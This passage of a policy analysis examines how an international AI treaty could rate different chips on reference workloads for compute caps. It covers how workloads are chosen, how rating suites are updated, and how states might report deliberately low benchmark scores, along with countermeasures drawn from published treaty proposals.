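| New suite × 0.67 | 67 | 60 | 6.7 | 10.0 |

Keeping the reference chip at 100 requires a factor of 1, while keeping the rival chip at 60 requires a factor of two-thirds. No single factor does both, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio between the chips at 0.9. Whatever the factor, Y's fleet counts 1.5 times as much as X's on the new suite. With a factor of 1, Y would have to give up a third of its chips, and with a factor of two-thirds, X could add 50,000. A factor between the two would give X some room to add chips and require Y to make some cuts.

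If the ratio had stayed at 0.6, the old suite would still have rated these two chips correctly, and the parties would not have needed a new one for them. An update that makes ratings more representative must shift the balance between owners of different chips, so negotiators could promise to preserve that balance only by keeping the error.

The parties could convert each state's allowance separately, as the EU did with each carmaker's target. Y's allowance would rise to 15 million points, and it could keep all its chips. But if Y later replaced its fleet with chips as good as the reference chip, it could own 150,000 of them, while X could still own only 100,000. The treaty would also have to specify in advance whether chips already counted keep their old rating until they are retired or take the new one at once.

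States may accept such shifts more easily if they agree on the method before they know whom it will favour. AI agents have recently made memory more valuable, but a move to diffusion language models would make arithmetic more valuable. A state that loses from one update might therefore gain from the next, though a state that expects to depend on one kind of chip for many years has less reason to take that chance.

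### Chaining, overlaps and gradual change

Statistical offices face a similar problem with consumer prices, because what people buy keeps changing. Many update the basket of goods every year and chain the new results to the old ones. Suppose the index has risen from 100 to 110 with the old basket. In the month the office switches to a new basket, that basket costs 200 euros, and a year later it costs 206. The office multiplies 110 by 206/200 and gets 113.3. It doesn't matter that the two baskets cost different amounts, because the office uses only the percentage change in the new basket's cost.

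Chaining works for a price index because the index compares a country with its own past. Enforcing equal caps means comparing two states at the same moment, so chaining would carry the old error forward. In the example above, the rival chip would enter the new period at 60. If better software then raised its score on the new suite by 20%, from 90 to 108, its chained rating would be 72 instead of 108. Chaining suits a treaty that limits how fast each state's computing power may grow, but not one that sets equal caps.

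Even a growth limit could fail. Suppose a state replaces a fleet of A chips with the same number of B chips while the suite is purely compute-bound. Its measured capacity falls to 0.3 of the original. The parties then adopt a purely memory-bound suite, and the state switches back to A chips, which multiplies its measured capacity by 150/200. It now has its original fleet, but its chained index is 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 of its starting value. Economists call this kind of error chain drift. No state would swap its whole fleet twice to lower its index, but one that buys new chips every year could get part of the benefit by choosing chips that the current suite underrates.

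Comparisons of price levels between countries are a closer parallel. Economists often compare prices in two countries twice, once with each country's basket of goods, and take the geometric mean of the two results. A treaty could likewise rate every chip on both states' workloads and take the geometric mean. If the rival chip scored 60 on X's work and 90 on Y's, its rating would be about 73. Each state's work would have equal influence, although the rating would not exactly match the chip's performance on either.

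Whatever the formula, the parties would need an overlap period in which they time the same chips on both the old and new suites. They would see who will gain and by how much before the new scores count, and engineers would have time to find mistakes in the tests. The treaty would have to name the suite that is binding during the overlap, as the EU did for cars. Engineers would also have to keep the software for the old tests working on new chips, which becomes harder when nobody uses those models.

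Phased weights would spread the shift over time. With a geometric mean, the combined rating is

rating = (old score)^(1 − w) × (new score)^w

where w is the weight of the new suite. If w rises by a quarter each year, the rival chip in the example changes as follows.

| Weight of the new suite | Rating of the rival chip | Rival chips allowed under a cap of 100,000 reference chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 166,700 |
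| 0.25 | 66.4 | 150,600 |
| 0.5 | 73.5 | 136,100 |
| 0.75 | 81.3 | 123,000 |
| 1 | 90.0 | 111,100 |

Each step cuts the number of chips allowed by just under 10%. If Y had bought its chips evenly over five years and used each one for five years, it would retire a fifth of them every year. It could meet each new limit by replacing only about half of the retired chips, without scrapping any chip early.

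But a four-year phase-in might end with full weight on a suite that was already badly outdated, since MLPerf Training dropped its Llama 3.1 405B test after one year. Two yearly steps would fit the pace of change better. Each would cut the number of rival chips allowed by about 18%, slightly less than the fifth that retire each year. For a larger shift or a younger fleet, the parties would have to choose between scrapping chips and tolerating a wrong rating for longer.

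Fixed review dates would make the parties look at the evidence regularly, but they might still disagree about it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a review conference about every five years, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document. An AI treaty would therefore need a default for when the parties disagree. If the old suite stayed in force, the state that gained from its errors could keep it by rejecting every replacement. If the new suite took effect unless both sides rejected it, neither state could block it alone, but each would have to trust whoever had designed the new tests.

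## Who could choose a treaty's workloads, and how tuning could be limited

The main published proposals for an AI treaty count operations or H100s rather than rating chips on reference workloads, so they don't need a rule for who chooses the tests. That choice would be contentious, because under a cap each state gains from tests on which its own chips do badly.

### What published proposals specify

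The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. It defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 15,824. The two definitions give different counts for some chips. Nvidia's GB300, which has unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic, counts for about 50% more by TPP than by its 16-bit speed.

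Scher and colleagues chose this unit because they think operations per second matter more in training than memory does. That is reasonable for pretraining but less convincing for reinforcement learning, which their draft also counts as training, because chips spend much of their time there on memory-bound decode.

The draft does use memory to decide which clusters need monitoring. An earlier version, *Article II* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considered only operations. The later version also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the total for 16 H100s, to prevent illicit training spread over many small sites. This reduces the largest unmonitored cluster of Nvidia H20s, which have slow arithmetic but a large memory, from 107 chips to 13.

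A technical body could change such definitions, but either member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could veto the change. In an emergency, the head of the body could alter some limits immediately, including the size of cluster that needs monitoring, for up to 30 days without the Council's approval. Those limits do not include the H100-equivalent. Amendments to the main text need consensus. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the same veto and a review conference every three years, an interval that Scher and colleagues concede may be too long. A state with a veto could keep an outdated unit in force if it gained from it.

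Other proposals go into less detail about ratings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including MIRI's. Four set thresholds in total operations, operations per second or H100s, and four leave the thresholds open. One would require a licence above 10¹⁷ operations per second, but the comparison does not give the number format. That threshold is about 101 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or 51 in 8-bit. The paper also leaves to future research who would run such a regime and how its members would settle disputes.

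The proposals without thresholds focus on verification. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how to locate chips and check what they run. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, expect companies to adapt their products to whatever the rules cover, as Nvidia did with its chips for China. They want rules that can evolve, but they don't propose a metric for chips or a vote for changing one.

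A working paper from the research organisation RAND comes closer to the problem of rating. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, want inspectors to check whether a state's declared work accounts for all the hours its chips ran:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak performance that the work achieves. If inspectors estimate it too low, a state can hide work. For example, inspectors might assume 40% utilisation and calculate that the declared work took 1,000 chip-hours. If the state's software reaches 50%, the work took only 800 chip-hours, which leaves 200 for secret work. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend high estimates of both peak performance and utilisation. They name no reference workloads, leave open which chips to count, and set no procedure for changing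 the measure.

Markets have gone further than treaty proposals in defining common units for different chips. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several units for trading computing time, including one that converts other chips' time to H100-hours at preset rates. The paper's own unit, for a Chinese computing network, combines five features of a chip, with weights that it proposes fitting to measured speeds. The calibrated ratings differ from ratings based on data sheets by 74% for AMD's MI300X and by 31% for Huawei's Ascend 910B, in opposite directions, so the choice of method changes the ratio between the two chips about 2.5-fold. But nobody can reproduce the calibrated ratings from the data sheets, so a treaty would need its own measurements.

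### The weights each side would want

None of these sources explains how rival states would agree on workloads, so the comparisons below are inferences from the cases above and the two invented chips, except where a source is cited.

Suppose state X owns type A chips, which are strong in arithmetic, and state Y owns type B chips, which are strong in memory bandwidth. The reference chip is a third design, with peak arithmetic throughput of 500 TFLOP/s and memory bandwidth of 2.5 terabytes per second. Each state may own the equivalent of 100,000 reference chips, and a chip's rating is a weighted geometric mean of its scores on compute-bound and memory-bound tasks.

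| Weight of the memory-bound task | Rating of A | Rating of B | A chips allowed | B chips allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.60 | 50,000 | 166,700 |
| 50% | 1.55 | 0.98 | 64,500 | 102,100 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 1.60 | 83,300 | 62,500 |

X would therefore argue for the bottom row and Y for the top one, whatever their chips actually do.

The two states do share an interest in the reference chip scoring well, because ratings are relative to it. If new software made that chip 25% faster and nobody retested A and B, each state could own 25% more chips. The cap would be looser, but neither state would have much reason to object. That is another reason to retest all the chips on the same date.

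### Four ways of choosing

| Method | Speed | Expertise | Capture by vendors | Exposure of secrets | Risk of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt an industry suite | About eight months for a new model | High | High | Low | Low |
| Technical body of the treaty | Fast if it has permanent staff | Hard to recruit | Moderate | Moderate | High if each side has a veto |
| Equal nomination | Fast | High | Each side's vendors influence half the tests | Low | Low |
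| Samples of declared use | Fast once records exist | Moderate | Low | High | Moderate |

A treaty could adopt an industry suite such as MLPerf by naming it. Finance has a precedent. Li, Liu and colleagues mention a unit for valuing GPU clusters as loan collateral, which the firm Symmetric Research calibrated on public MLCommons benchmarks. But a lender can allow a margin for error, while a state at its limit has to know exactly how many chips it may keep. If the treaty adopted each new version automatically, the chip makers that vote in MLCommons could change a state's allowance, and Huawei would have no say. If the treaty named a fixed version, the tests would soon be outdated. Giving half the weight to a Chinese suite would be more balanced but would not solve either problem.

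A technical body like the one in MIRI's draft could prepare tests in advance and time chips itself. It would need engineers who can write fast code for every important chip, and most such engineers work for the vendors or the AI laboratories. Companies might also be reluctant to share their workloads. The draft requires the body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so an American laboratory that submitted a trace would be showing it to the Chinese government. The veto also makes deadlock likely, because almost any new test lowers one side's allowance relative to the other's.

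With equal nomination, each side picks half the tests and all tests count equally. The states then need to agree only on the rule, and they can nominate public models, which reveal nothing secret. But the resulting rating can be inaccurate. X would nominate memory-bound tasks and Y compute-bound ones, which leads to the middle row of the table whatever the chips are used for. If memory-bound work deserved 70% of the weight, a B chip should count as 0.85 of an A, but equal nomination would put it at 0.63. States might also nominate extreme cases. For example, X could choose a model slightly too large for the memory of one A chip, so that its own chips would have to work in pairs. To discourage this, each side could nominate one extra test and let the other side remove one.

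Inspectors could instead draw workloads at random from records of what the chips ran, in proportion to chip-hours. MIRI's draft already requires states to report every training run above 10²² operations, along with the code and data, though inference would need separate records. Random sampling would leave less to argue about. A state could distort the sample with decoy work, but this would take a lot of chip time. To raise the share of memory-bound work from 50% to 60%, it would have to add memory-bound decoys equal to a quarter of its existing chip-hours.

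Secrecy is harder to deal with. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have inspected, in which software could analyse secret material without showing it to either of them. Nobody has built such a data centre yet, but its software could work out how a secret model loads a chip and look for a public model that loads it in the same way.

Declared use may also be the wrong thing to sample. Under a ban on large training runs, chips would presumably spend most of their time running existing models. But if the parties fear that a state might break the ban, they need to know how fast its chips could train models. If much of the permitted work was memory-bound, a sample of it could greatly overstate the threat from B chips. The negotiators would have to settle which kind of work the treaty is meant to limit before anyone could judge whether a test was representative.

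If the aim is to limit the computing power that states actually use, a combination of sampling and nomination looks best. The technical body would sample declared use and build tests from the samples using public models, and its choice would stand unless both states rejected it. If a state withheld its records, the other state would nominate all the tests for that year. This penalty would give both states a strong reason to supply records, though it could not guarantee that the records were complete.

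### When a low score is an advantage

Li, Liu and colleagues designed their spot checks for a market, where sellers exaggerate. The checks are meant to make it unprofitable for a data centre to claim more capacity than it has. A state under a treaty cap has the opposite incentive, to claim less capacity than it has.

MLPerf's rules were written for submitters who want high scores, so they do not forbid slow code. A submitter who wanted a low score could run the reference code unchanged, use 16-bit arithmetic where 4-bit would do, serve small batches, or leave chips waiting for one another.

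Commercial pressure would discourage some chipmakers from deliberately publishing poor results. Nvidia needs good results to sell its products around the world, so it could hardly publish poor ones to please its government. But Nvidia could still tune for models outside the treaty's suite and neglect those inside it. A company that sold mainly to domestic customers would lose less by publishing poor results.

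A state could also lower its ratings by choosing the test. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers. In a given time, one can do 100 operations of type 1 or 200 of type 2, and the other can do 200 of type 1 or 100 of type 2. If the owner may say which type each server ran, it can declare 100 operations on each while doing 200, hiding half its work. A treaty would have the same loophole if a state could choose a different test for each of its chips, so every chip has to run every test with the same weights.

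Slow running is harder to prevent, but there are at least three possible responses. The first is to let the other party do the testing, since X would have an incentive to make Y's chips run as fast as possible. Inspectors would have to pick the chips at random so that Y could not hand over deliberately slowed ones. X's engineers would also need the compilers and documentation. This would be easier for Nvidia's chips than for Huawei's.

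The treaty could also use the fastest valid result from anyone, perhaps with a prize for improving it. But that result would not reflect software that a laboratory keeps private. If the best public result is 200 and the laboratory's private code reaches 300, the state can own 50% more chips than it should.

A floor based on specifications would limit the damage. For instance, the treaty could assume that every chip reaches at least 60% of the speed the roofline predicts. A chip maker may collude with its government, so Baker and colleagues suggest estimating a chip's peak by comparing it with known chips or, more precisely, by removing its layers and scanning them. Some honest owners might be unable to reach the floor. For a similar problem in their own scheme, Baker and colleagues suggest helping owners improve their software.

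The three replies fit together in one rule:

speed used for the rating = highest of (owner's result, other party's result, anyone else's valid result, floor)

On the memory-bound task, the roofline limit for chip B is 200 TFLOP/s, so a floor at 60% of that limit would be 120 TFLOP/s. If the owner reports 90, an independent team gets 140 and the other party gets 150, the rating would use the highest result, 150. If it used the owner's figure instead, the state could own 67% more chips. If nobody outside the state could program the chip, the floor would apply, and the rating would come from specifications alone.

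The highest valid result can't overstate what a chip can do on the tested task, but it can overstate what the chip does on other work. X's engineers could write code for B chips that speeds up the treaty's tests and little else, which would raise B's rating and cut Y's allowance. Narrow tuning would then return, with each side tuning the other's chips. The parties would still need something like SPEC's requirement that an optimisation also speed up an independent, real program.

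### Safeguards for the tests

Secret tests are the obvious defence against narrow tuning. Harack and colleagues recommend building the system for evaluating AI models in the open while keeping some of the test content secret, so that nobody can "teach to the test". They also note that a state may refuse to run code it hasn't seen, but can prepare for the code once it has seen it.

Randomised variants largely avoid this difficulty for chips. The parties could publish a program that generates tests, with ranges for features such as context length and the number of experts. Just before testing, they would draw a random number to select the variants. So that neither side could predict or control the draw, each state could choose a number and lodge it in what Harack and colleagues call a cryptographic escrow, which commits a party to information without revealing it. Once both had done so, they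 would reveal their numbers and use the sum to select the tests.

The designers would need to choose the ranges carefully, because a small random change in a model's size could change how two chips compare. Ignoring the KV cache, a 75-gigabyte model fits on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, but an 85-gigabyte model needs two. An H20, with 96 gigabytes, can hold either. The designers would have to avoid ranges that cross such memory limits or average over many draws.

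Using several different workloads reduces the effect of tuning for any one of them, as it does in SPEC's suites. But using varied workloads or keeping them secret does little to stop a state that wants a low score, because it can halve its rating by running every test at half speed, without knowing anything about the tests.

Rotating the weights would make it risky for a state to buy chips that suit one formula, but it would also make the limit unpredictable. If the weight of the memory-bound task rose from 40% to 60%, a B chip's rating relative to an A would rise from 0.54 to 0.73. With A as the reference chip, a state at its limit would have to give up about a quarter of its B chips, even though the chips had not changed. A much narrower range of weights would be more acceptable, but it would do less to deter states from buying chips to suit one formula.

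Data from ordinary operation are the best check on low scores. If a chip scored 90 in its test but inspectors saw it reach 150 on similar work in a data centre, they would know the test score was too low. A state could avoid discovery by always running its chips slowly, but it would gain nothing in normal use. At 60% of full speed, it could own 67% more chips, but the larger fleet would do only as much work as the smaller one at full speed, and the state would have to pay for the extra chips and electricity.

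Baker and colleagues say there is no simple way to work out a running chip's rate of computation from outside, because utilisation ranges from below 1% to about 90% and power use depends on many other things. They suggest measuring at random times, or so often that slowing the chips before each measurement would be impractical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses counting operations on the chip itself, and for international agreements it favours using a separate, enclosed processor to do the counting. Inspectors would still have to know what the chip was running, since a low count could result from memory-bound work rather than slow software.

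Two weak checks can be much stronger together. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a cheat has a 20% chance of getting past one check and a 5% chance of getting past another. If the checks are independent, it has a 1% chance of getting past both. A test by the other party and a measurement in the data centre could come close to being independent, as long as they did not both rely on software from the chip's maker.

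The penalty also has to be larger when cheating is less likely to be discovered. Suppose a state gains the equivalent of 60,000 chips by scoring low. If inspectors have a one-in-four chance of noticing, the state still gains on average by cheating unless the penalty exceeds the equivalent of 240,000 chips. With a four-in-five chance, a penalty of just over 75,000 is enough.

Even perfect operating data would not reveal fast software that a state kept in reserve. The state could run its chips slowly for years, accept the expense, and switch to the faster code in a crisis. In the example above, its fleet would then immediately exceed the cap by 67%. A rating floor based on chip specifications protects against this better than any record of past use, because it limits how far a chip's rating can fall below its potential.
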